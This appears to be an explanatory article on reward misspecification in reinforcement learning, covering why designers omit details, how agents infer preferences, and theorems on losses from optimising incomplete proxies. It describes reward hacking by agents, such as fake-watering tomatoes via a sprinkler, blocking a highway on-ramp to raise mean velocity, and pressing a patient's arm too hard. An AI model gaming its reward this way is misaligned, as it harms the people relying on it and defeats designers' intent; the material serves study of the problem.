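# How agents recover task details that a reward function leaves out

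## Reward functions and the people who write them

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action of an agent. Designers build the agent to maximise the total of those numbers over time, so the rule largely determines what a capable agent will do. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, starts from such a rule, as do many planners that plot a path for a robot arm.

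Somebody has to write the reward function or supply the evidence from which a program can learn it. People usually capture the main goal and miss some of the rest. An engineer who wants a robot arm to bring coffee across a table will remember to reward a quick arrival and a level cup, but may not think of the laptop in between. The laptop is then an omitted detail, which is something the person cares about that the reward function ignores or weighs wrongly. An agent may still be able to recover it, because people reveal what they care about in many ways besides the reward function.

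### States, features and weights

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward function r. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a robot arm, a state might be the position and speed of every joint, and an action might be the torque applied at each joint. Many versions add a horizon, which is the number of steps before a run ends, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

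A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory ξ, the whole sequence of states and actions. A trajectory's return is the sum of the rewards along it, and a better policy has a higher average return.

Reward functions for robots often have a simple inner structure. A feature, φ, is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the cup's distance from the laptop. Each feature has a weight, w, that says how much it matters and in which direction. The reward is the weighted sum:

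r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Without discounting, one can add up each feature over the whole trajectory and then apply the weights once. So two trajectories with the same feature totals get the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. Giving a feature zero weight has the same effect on the reward as leaving it out.

Listing everything a reward function should account for is hard for any task in the physical world. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. The writer of the reward function must find all such attributes, measure each one, and combine the measurements into one number. Passengers, pedestrians and regulators would also weigh the attributes differently, so it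 is doubtful that a car has a single correct set of weights. Choosing weights is easier when the task serves one person, such as getting them a cup of coffee.

Even for one owner, the approach assumes that what a person wants can take the form of a sum of numbers. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called the claim that it always can the reward hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly what it requires of a person's preferences. Four of the conditions are the classical axioms of expected utility:

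- The person can rank any two outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, or call them equally good.
- The rankings never run in a circle.
- Mixing the same third outcome into both sides of a choice does not reverse it.
- For any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

The fifth condition, which concerns time, is that putting the same step in front of two histories must scale the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. A suitable reward function and discount exist if and only if all five conditions hold. The first condition is the easiest to doubt in a household, since someone may have no view on how many seconds of delay a safer laptop is worth. Researchers who study omitted details mostly assume that a right answer exists.

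### The true reward and the proxy

The true reward is the function assumed to express everything the person wants from the task. Nobody can observe it directly. In the weighted form, its weights are w*. The proxy reward is the function that somebody writes down or a program learns, and it stands in for the true reward.

A proxy can differ from the true reward and do no harm. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, therefore define misspecification by its effect on behaviour. Let J(π) be the return that a policy π earns on average under the true reward. Let π̂ be a policy that is best for the proxy, and π* one that is best for the true reward. The proxy is misspecified in a given environment if

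J(π̂) < J(π*).

The policy that is best for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the policy that is best for the true reward. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward.

The coffee and laptop example comes from a user study. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) gave a robot arm carrying a cup a deliberately wrong objective and asked ten participants to correct it by pushing the arm. In one task, the arm planned to carry the cup over a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a similar scene in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where a simulated arm carries coffee past a laptop and a person, with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions. Four features matter in this task: the horizontal distances to the laptop and to the person, the height above the table, and how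 upright the cup stays.

A smaller version with invented numbers illustrates misspecification. Suppose the written reward subtracts 1 for every second the trip takes and 5 for every second the cup is tipped over, but has no term for the laptop. The owner of the coffee agrees with both weights but would also subtract 2 for every second the cup is near the laptop. The arm can take two paths, and the cup stays level on both.

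| Path | Seconds taken | Seconds tipped | Seconds near the laptop | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over the laptop | 6 | 0 | 4 | −6 | −6 − 8 = −14 |
| Long, around the laptop | 9 | 0 | 0 | −9 | −9 |

The short path scores −6 on the proxy reward and the alternative scores −9, so the arm takes the short path. On the true reward, the short path scores −14 and the alternative scores −9, which is the best the arm could have done. The proxy is misspecified because it led the arm to choose the path with the lower true reward.

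This happens only if the owner's weight on the laptop is above 0.75 per second, because the detour adds three seconds of travel and avoids four seconds near the laptop. At a weight of 0.5, the owner would still prefer the short path, and the same incomplete proxy would count as correctly specified. The proxy would also count as correct if the laptop sat at the other end of the table, and a designer who tests the arm on a clear table won't notice the omission.

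### How people write them

Reward functions written by experts can also fail when the layout changes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) had 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write a reward function for a small grid world. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions made the right behaviour optimal. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did.

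Most participants made the mistake of grading each state by itself, although the agent maximises its total reward over all steps. They reasoned that being both fed and watered is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and the other two states fall somewhere between. One participant gave 0.3 points for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that function was to stand at the water and drink for ever. A function that gave 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked, and the available algorithms could learn from it, but nearly everyone added something to it.

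This was one toy problem in a one-hour session, and most of the participants were students, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how a professional team with months to work would do. The participants' way of working does seem to be common. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, which means writing one, training an agent, watching it and adjusting the numbers.

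Language models can now run that loop themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots and reports that the reward functions they write typically far surpass human ones on benchmarks. But a benchmark scores behaviour with its own reward function, which can also have gaps. On simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and two human raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both co-wrote the study, but their judgement can't easily explain why scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well on tasks that called for walking or crawling. Having a language model write the reward function doesn't settle how to find out what the person wanted.

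### Learning the weights from what people do

An agent can treat w* as unknown, keep several candidate sets of weights, and update its confidence in each based on what people do. This requires a model of how a person's choices depend on what they want.

The most common one is the noisily rational model, which assumes that people choose better options more often, though not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it a general form. A person picks an option c from a set C. Each option corresponds to some robot behaviour, whose reward is R(c). Then

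P(c) = exp(β·R(c)) / (the sum of exp(β·R(c′)) over every option c′ in C).

The probability of a choice is thus proportional to exp(β × reward). The parameter β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential as the distribution that assumes the least about a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. A wider margin means a smaller β.

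With two options the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to rank things from pairwise contests:

P(ξ₁ over ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)])).

Rewards affect a person's choice only through the difference in reward between the options. Doubling every weight in w and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot separate how much a person cares from how reliably they choose. Merker and colleagues keep the scale within bounds by limiting the overall size of w for their robot.

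In the table example, suppose the agent thinks the laptop either does not matter (weight 0) or does (weight −2). The designer left the laptop out of the reward function, so the agent starts with 80% probability on the first possibility and 20% on the second. It shows the owner both paths, and the owner picks the long one. In this example, β = 0.5.

If the laptop does not matter, the long path is worse by 3, and the formula gives an 18% chance that the owner would pick it. If the laptop matters, the long path is better by 5 and the chance is 92%. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what the agent saw, then rescales the results to add up to one:

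P(laptop matters | long path chosen) = (0.2 × 0.92) / (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.18) ≈ 0.56.

The result is the agent's posterior, the probability it assigns to each possible true reward after taking the human input into account. One answer has raised the laptop's probability from 20% to 56%, and a second independent answer of the same kind would raise it to about 87%. With β = 1, a single answer would have raised it to 84%. An agent will therefore become confident too soon if it overrates people's reliability, and ask more questions than it needs to if it underrates it.

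This example shows two limits. First, if both paths had passed equally close to the laptop, both possibilities would have predicted the same answer, and the owner's choice would have taught the agent nothing about the laptop. Second, "distance to the laptop" was already on the agent's list of features. If it had been missing, the agent could not have learned its weight from any number of answers.

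The model also treats mistakes as noise that depends only on the gap in reward. A single β cannot express the mistake of a person who is busy watching the cup and never looks at the laptop, because that person makes the same mistake every time.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assumed that the demonstrator maximises a weighted sum of known features, the same w·φ as above.

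The noisily rational model treats a demonstration as a choice from every trajectory the person could have performed. That makes it more informative than a choice between two, but the agent has to guess what the alternatives were. If the owner of the coffee guides the arm over the laptop because a chair blocks the other side, an agent that does not know about the chair will conclude that the laptop is unimportant. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the robot creates the alternatives itself by altering what the person did, and learns a reward that scores the original above the altered versions.

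Some choices hardly look like choices. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, and so has shown a preference for the run that stops there. The same reasoning extends to each of these kinds of human input:

- The written reward: a designer picked this function because it gave good behaviour in the situations they had in mind.
- The state of the world: people have already arranged their surroundings partly to suit themselves.
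- Corrections: a person changes what the agent is doing, for example by pushing the arm away from the laptop.
- Demonstrations: a person performs the task to show how it should go.
- Preference comparisons: a person picks the better of two trajectories or answers.
- Words: a person says what they want, or leaves it unsaid because it seems obvious.

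## What a first specification misses

How an agent can recover a missing detail depends on why it was left out. An agent that sees a room full of unbroken vases has evidence that the owner wants them intact, but it can't learn from the room how the owner wants a car to take corners. Six reasons for omission are worth distinguishing, though several can apply to the same detail.

### Why details go missing

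People rarely ask for things to stay as they are. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, sends it to a purple door, with a vase standing on the shortest path. The reward function rewards the robot for being at the door but has no term for the vase, which Alice didn't mention because it was already as she wanted it. The best policy under this reward function is to take the shortest path and break the vase.

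Nobody could list everything in the room that should stay as it is. Artificial intelligence researchers met a similar difficulty when they tried to reason about actions in logic. A rule that moving a cup changes the cup's position does not imply that the table keeps its colour, so the programmer must state what stays the same as well as what each action changes. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this the frame problem. Shah and colleagues point out that reward functions tend to have the same gap, because they specify the task but not what it should leave undisturbed. In the logic program, the missing statements prevent a correct prediction about the table. Alice's robot can already predict exactly what will happen to the vase, but its reward function gives it no reason to go around it.

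An instruction to change as little as possible would protect the vase, but it would also discourage changes that people want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a robot asked to get coffee. The robot might buy the coffee instead of making it, because making it affects the water and the coffee maker.

Other missing details concern situations the designer did not have in mind. Shah and Krasheninnikov also imagine a robot waiter that earns 1 point for each dish it serves, with later points discounted so that it hurries. If the power goes out, the waiter will keep trying to serve dishes, even though people would rather it helped or stayed out of the way.

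In the grid-world study by Booth and colleagues, many of the reward functions worked when food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart. The software picked a layout at random for each training run, and participants tried about four reward functions on average, so some participants may never have seen the hardest layouts.

A designer can also weigh a trade-off carefully and still omit one of its downsides. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses a simulator of COVID-19 in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. A policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions based on test results. The written reward balances public health against the economy but ignores the political consequences of lockdowns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the policy trained on it keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are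 low. Pan and colleagues made the omission on purpose, so the case illustrates the effect of leaving something out but gives no evidence of how often designers do so by accident.

A designer can easily leave out how a task should be done, because the task can be completed without that detail. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress towards the destination but not the passengers' experience. The car may then accelerate hard and jerkily, since the reward doesn't penalize discomfort.

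How a task should be done is also partly a matter of personal taste, so a designer can't always fill it in from common sense. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters mostly agreed on whether a simulated robot had completed its task (the correlation between their ratings was 0.83), but they agreed less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). The disagreement depended on the kind of robot. For humanoids, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were zero, and the raters were highly confident of every one. They were much less confident about robot arms. People may share a standard for how a body should walk but not for how an arm should push a button.

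A person can know about a detail, care about it, and still give it too little attention while teaching. For example, the coffee owner who watches only the cup may push the arm to keep the cup upright but let the arm drift over the laptop, which looks to the agent like evidence that the owner doesn't care about the laptop. This inattention is more troublesome than the forgotten vase because the owner's correction misleads the agent, whereas Alice's instruction just leaves out vases.

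Finally, the agent may have no feature that represents the detail. Some of the systems that write reward functions in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rely on a vision model to rate the robot's performance from video frames. That may work for pressing a button, but it works less well for scratching a patient's itch, where contact force matters and is hard to see. Even the human raters struggled with video alone. Their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on tabletop tasks, but only 0.36 on care tasks. The paper proposes giving the vision model the relevant quantities as well as the video frames, though someone must first work out which quantities are relevant.

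### Leaving something out or measuring it wrongly

A reward function can also include the right concern but measure it badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use four test environments, three of which Pan and colleagues had already used. Each has a written reward that differs from its true reward.

| Task | What the written reward favours | What it misses | What the trained policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
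| Set pandemic restrictions | Good health and economic outcomes | The political cost of lockdowns | Keeps restrictions high when infections are low |
| Give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes | Low spending on treatment | The patient's health risk | Saves money at the expense of health |
| Steer autonomous vehicles that are merging onto a highway | High mean velocity of all vehicles | Commute time | Blocks the on-ramp |
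| Water tomatoes in a grid world | Tomatoes that look watered | Whether they have water | Visits a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

The pandemic reward rightly includes health and the economy but omits a third term. The traffic reward does include a term for traffic flow, but it measures flow by mean velocity. When the autonomous vehicles stop on the ramp, the cars on the highway no longer have to slow down for merging cars, and the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If all 22 travel at 20 metres per second during the merge, the mean is 20. If the 2 on the ramp stop and the other 20 speed up to 25, the mean rises to 22.7, even though the cars on the ramp are not moving.

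In the tomato world, the agent can reach a sprinkler state in which the tomatoes look watered. The reward function counts tomatoes that look watered, so it rewards the agent for watering that has not happened. The robot waiter could similarly split one dish into several smaller ones and earn a point for each.

When a term is missing, the reward function neither rewards nor penalises the harm. The robot gains nothing from breaking the vase itself, and breaks it only because the path through it is shorter. If the vase stood in a corner, the same reward function would do no harm. A wrong measure, however, can reward the bad behaviour directly, so an agent that gets better at raising its reward may find the sprinkler wherever it is.

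The line between them blurs quickly, however. Pan and colleagues sort errors into three types:

- Misweighting: the reward function has the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance.
- Ontological error: it uses different concerns to capture the same idea.
- Wrong scope: it measures the right thing in too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

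They classify both ignoring political cost and substituting velocity for commute time as ontological errors. One could equally call the unmonitored streets an omission or a bad measurement of congestion.

The mathematics doesn't settle the matter either. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, any true reward r can be written as the proxy r̂ plus a correction g:

r = r̂ + g

Formally, then, every error is a missing term. Adding a penalty for vehicles stuck on the ramp could repair the traffic reward without replacing mean velocity. The distinction is about what the designer had in mind, but it is still useful. Asking "what else matters?" may remind a designer of political cost, but it probably won't expose the problem with mean velocity, because traffic flow is already on the list.

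Which detail counts as omitted also depends on whose objective is taken as the true one. In the insulin simulator, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat health as the true objective and spending as the proxy, whereas Pan and colleagues used a proxy that rewarded health alone and omitted the economic cost of treatment.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes one hypothesis to explain all such errors: a reward function compresses a rich objective into a number, so it gives the same score to behaviours that a person would tell apart. This describes the vase well, because a trip that breaks it earns the same reward as an equally long trip that spares it. It also describes the tomatoes, but it fits the traffic reward less well, because mean velocity gives the blocked ramp a higher score than the successful merge.

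### Whether designers notice

Designers usually rely on trial and error to catch such mistakes. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them closely. Eight teams described how they had designed their reward function, and all eight had used trial and error.

Knox and colleagues were able to use nine of the reward functions to compare two runs, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. At least some of these seven included a collision penalty, but the problem was its size relative to the points for progress, which is hard to judge by looking at the numbers.

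A stricter test asks how much risk a reward function accepts. Let G be the total reward of a run, and let p be the probability of arriving safely. The function is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash) = G(parked).

A toy example in Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, assigns 10 to a successful drive, −50 to a crash and 0 to staying parked. The ordering looks sensible, but driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when the chance of success is 5/6, so the function favours driving whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. When Knox and colleagues applied the test to the nine published functions, all nine favoured driving even at about 2,000 times the crash rate they roughly estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States.

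One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Another argument for small collision penalties is that a large one may teach an inexperienced agent never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Designers should not treat a penalty that helps an agent learn as a statement of what people want.

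Comparing crashing with parking is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Another is to look for missing attributes, but the check cannot supply a list of them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

Another weakness of judging a reward function by watching a trained agent is that the agent's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them did at the real task, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The rank correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A training run's success or failure is therefore weak evidence of whether the reward function is right.

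Newer work tries to give designers feedback without training an agent at all. Muslimani and colleagues propose a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person who knows the task ranks some runs, and the program counts the pairs that the reward function puts in the same order (P) and in the opposite order (Q). Without ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q).

The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In the driving example, suppose we add a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. The four options make six pairs. A cautious person would disagree with the reward function about only one pair, since the function prefers the gamble to staying parked. The score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

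They tested the score on 11 practitioners, who had to choose the better of two reward functions for a grid world like the one Booth and colleagues used. All could consult a ranking of 12 runs, with videos. Using only these, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. Adding the score raised their accuracy to 93%. One participant said the runs contained all the necessary information but were hard and slow to go through, which suggests that attention was a large part of the problem. The ranking came from the task's performance measure, so the "expert" in this study made no ranking mistakes.

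*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) moved on to tuning, with eleven practitioners adjusting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. One author had chosen the better run in each of 148 pairs of videos, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. All of them could see the total reward that their current weights gave to each run, and six could also see the alignment score. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% of the time in the group without it (p = 0.042). The groups were so small that the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow with the score, since participants changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it.

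Both studies concern how to weigh features that the reward function already includes. The Lunar Lander study explicitly assumes that its eight features are enough to express the goal. An alignment score could reveal a missing feature if no choice of weights matched the person's ranking. But this works only if the runs differ in the missing detail. For example, a reward function that ignores vases can get a perfect score if every video shows an intact vase.

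*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) has the designer begin by writing down every objective that comes to mind and asking why each one matters, repeating the question until the answers are fundamental. "Avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" lead to minimising cost, while "drive safely" and "drive smoothly" lead to fewer collisions and less discomfort for passengers. The designer then finds something measurable for each objective, drops redundant measurements, and sets the weights by comparing pairs of hypothetical runs.

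The paper develops the procedure and its theory, and leaves trials with people for later. Asking why should help with costs and with the manner of doing a task, because it leads from a habit, such as avoiding tolls, to the reason behind it. It seems less suited to things that are already as the person wants them. For example, asking why Alice wants the robot at the purple door will not lead to the vase. The next step can also introduce a faulty measure again. One of the paper's examples uses peak acceleration or jerk to measure collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting someone will also score badly.

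### What "minor" means

The size of an omission from a specification is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Omitted details often look minor, and may amount to a single missing term in an otherwise sound reward function.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch using a reward function that a language model had written. The robot scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A limit on contact force would be a small addition to the specification, and a human carer would hardly need to be told about it.

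A large gap can also be harmless. In one of their nine test cases, Pan and colleagues took an Atari game in which a plane earns points by destroying enemies, and instead rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Although this looks close to the opposite of the original goal, larger models usually got better at the real game too, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints, which earn points. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases.

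## Why a small omission can cost a lot

A proxy reward can mislead an agent only if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a true reward and a proxy "hackable" if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. The coffee arm's two paths meet that definition. The paper concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards to be safe to optimise. But a designer can't use the definition to tell whether the agent will end up at the bad policy, or how much worse that policy is.

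In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied an agent that indefinitely optimises an incomplete proxy for what a person wants. They proved that, under certain conditions, leaving out a single thing the person cares about makes the eventual loss arbitrarily large.

### An incomplete proxy and limited resources

The model describes the world by L attributes, all of which the person cares about. A utility function U assigns each state of the world a number and serves as the true reward. The proxy utility depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C could be the hours a plan needs minus the hours available. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. Both U and C rise whenever any attribute rises, so the person always prefers more of each attribute, but providing it uses up more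 of the limited resources.

The robot changes the world a little at a time and, given long enough, raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

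This might be harmless, because the lowest value of an attribute might be perfectly tolerable. The main theorem needs two more conditions:

- For every level u, the set of affordable states with a utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, someone who keeps changing the world in any one direction eventually reaches a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u.
- The lowest possible value of some omitted attribute is low enough.

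Then, for any level u, full optimisation of the proxy eventually takes true utility below u and keeps it there, provided the proxy itself approaches its maximum steadily. (If the proxy keeps dipping on the way up, the theorem guarantees only that true utility keeps returning to u or below.)

The proof extends the swapping argument. It starts with the set of all feasible states whose true utility is at least u. Because the set is compact, one of these states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can shift a little more from the omitted attribute to a counted one, which raises the proxy score further. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set and its true utility is below u. A robot that optimises fully will reach proxy scores that high.

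Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give simpler conditions that guarantee compactness: utility and cost are both sums with one term per attribute, each extra unit of an attribute adds at least some fixed amount to the cost, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

### Ten hours to divide

Suppose a household robot has ten hours a day to divide between cleaning (x₁) and cooking (x₂). The family's true utility is

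U = ln x₁ + ln x₂, with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10,

but the proxy counts only cleaning. At first, the robot cleans for one hour, cooks for five and stands idle for four. The last column of the table replaces the family's utility with ln(1 + x₁) + ln(1 + x₂), which cannot fall below zero because nobody can cook for less than zero hours.

| Hours cleaning (the proxy) | Hours cooking | ln x₁ + ln x₂ | ln(1 + x₁) + ln(1 + x₂) |
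|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.61 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 3.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 2.48 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 | 2.40 |

The proxy works well at first. The robot fills its idle hours with cleaning, and true utility doubles from 1.61 to its maximum of 3.22. After that, every extra minute of cleaning takes a minute from cooking. True utility is back to its starting level when about half an hour of cooking remains. It is −4.61 when four seconds remain, and it falls without limit as cooking time approaches zero. The proxy rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

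In the last column, the robot makes the same choices, again giving up cooking entirely. The family ends at 2.40, slightly below where it began and well below the best it could have had, but not ruined. Both versions have limited resources and diminishing returns, but only in the second is the harm from losing all the cooking finite. The second version is more realistic if the family can order a meal when the robot doesn't cook.

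Setting a minimum for the attribute has a similar effect. If the robot must cook for at least an hour, it ends up cleaning for nine hours and cooking for one. The family is then better off than at the start, even under the first utility function (2.20 compared with 1.61).

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that the theorem doesn't establish that optimising a proxy makes things worse in any actual case, because the real lower limits may not be low enough. The theorem also excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although a proxy can plainly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, full optimisation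 of the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

The family with the floored utility barely meets Neth's condition. If the robot had started with four hours of cooking instead of five, the family's utility would have started at 2.30, and the robot that only cleans would have been an improvement. Neth's version guarantees a smaller loss than the original theorem, but it is more plausible for a real household. Like the original, it concerns the long run and doesn't predict how soon the loss begins.

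The result also depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes for resources. One anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the paper thought that much of the argument rested on requiring U and C to rise with every attribute. In the coffee arm example, the competition is limited. The arm saves three seconds by passing over the laptop but can gain nothing more by disregarding it. The owner therefore loses 5 points of true reward because of the omission, and no more than that however capable the arm becomes.

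### Bounded losses

Economists have a related model of employees who neglect whatever their employer doesn't measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply it to AI agents. An agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, and an evaluation system covers only some of them. The agent may partly share the designer's goals, so it still gives the unmeasured dimensions some weight. A number λ between 0 and 1 is the degree to which the evaluation drives its behaviour. If w is the true weight of a dimension and r is its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if the weight were

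λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured dimension, and
(1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

In the floored version of the household, with λ = 0.5 and all other weights equal to 1, the agent spends seven hours cleaning and three cooking. The family's utility is then 3.47, compared with a best possible 3.58. The agent neglects cooking, as Wang and Huang prove it must, but the loss is small.

The paper predicts that reward hacking will get worse as agents gain tools, because each interacting pair of tools adds at least one dimension of quality that can go wrong. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. If resources for evaluation grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that evaluation covers falls towards zero. The paper concludes that the severity of reward hacking grows "without bound". This goes further than the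 proof, because a falling share of covered dimensions does damage only to the extent that the uncovered ones matter.

Even when there's a limit to how badly an agent can do, a small error in its reward function may be enough to reach that limit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example with three states. A goal state gives a large reward M. The agent can reach it only through a preparatory state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. After the goal, the agent returns to a waiting state, which gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε.

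Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and gives the preparatory state a reward of 5 instead of −1, an error of 6 points on a scale that runs to 100. On this proxy the full cycle earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the preparatory state earns 5 per step. The best policy for the proxy is therefore to stay there forever, which earns −1 per step on the true reward, the lowest any policy can get.

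A small omission can do a lot of harm when the agent can't visit the most rewarding state often but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only as a step on the way. One example in the 2025 paper is an agent that played the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The grid-world participant who gave points for being hungry but not thirsty made much the same mistake, because drinking was only a step towards being able to eat.

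### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to prevent the loss. In the first, the robot's objective can refer to the full state of the world. The proxy counts only J attributes, but the robot must keep all the others at their starting values. The person writes a proxy that matches true utility while the omitted attributes stay fixed, so anything that raises the proxy also raises true utility.

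In the household, the robot would keep its five hours of cooking and spend its idle time cleaning, which happens to give the best possible result, 3.22. If it had started with two hours of cooking, it would have stopped at two hours of cooking and eight of cleaning. That result is worth 2.77, which is better than the start but below the best possible.

The hard part of this remedy is holding constant many attributes that nobody has listed, and doing so may not be desirable. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that if the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree to keep it the same height. The remedy suits a world in which nothing changes unless the robot changes it.

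The second remedy is for a person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy. The only sure protection would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which disturbs each attribute no more than its gain on the proxy requires.

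The person then needs to know which attributes matter most at the moment. The paper defines the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the household, the sensitivity of cleaning is 1/x₁ and that of cooking is 1/x₂. If the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, with the trade-offs between them taken from U, an efficient robot that raises the proxy also raises true utility, as long as it stays close enough to the starting point. The guarantee lapses when the most sensitive omitted attribute matters as much as one in the proxy.

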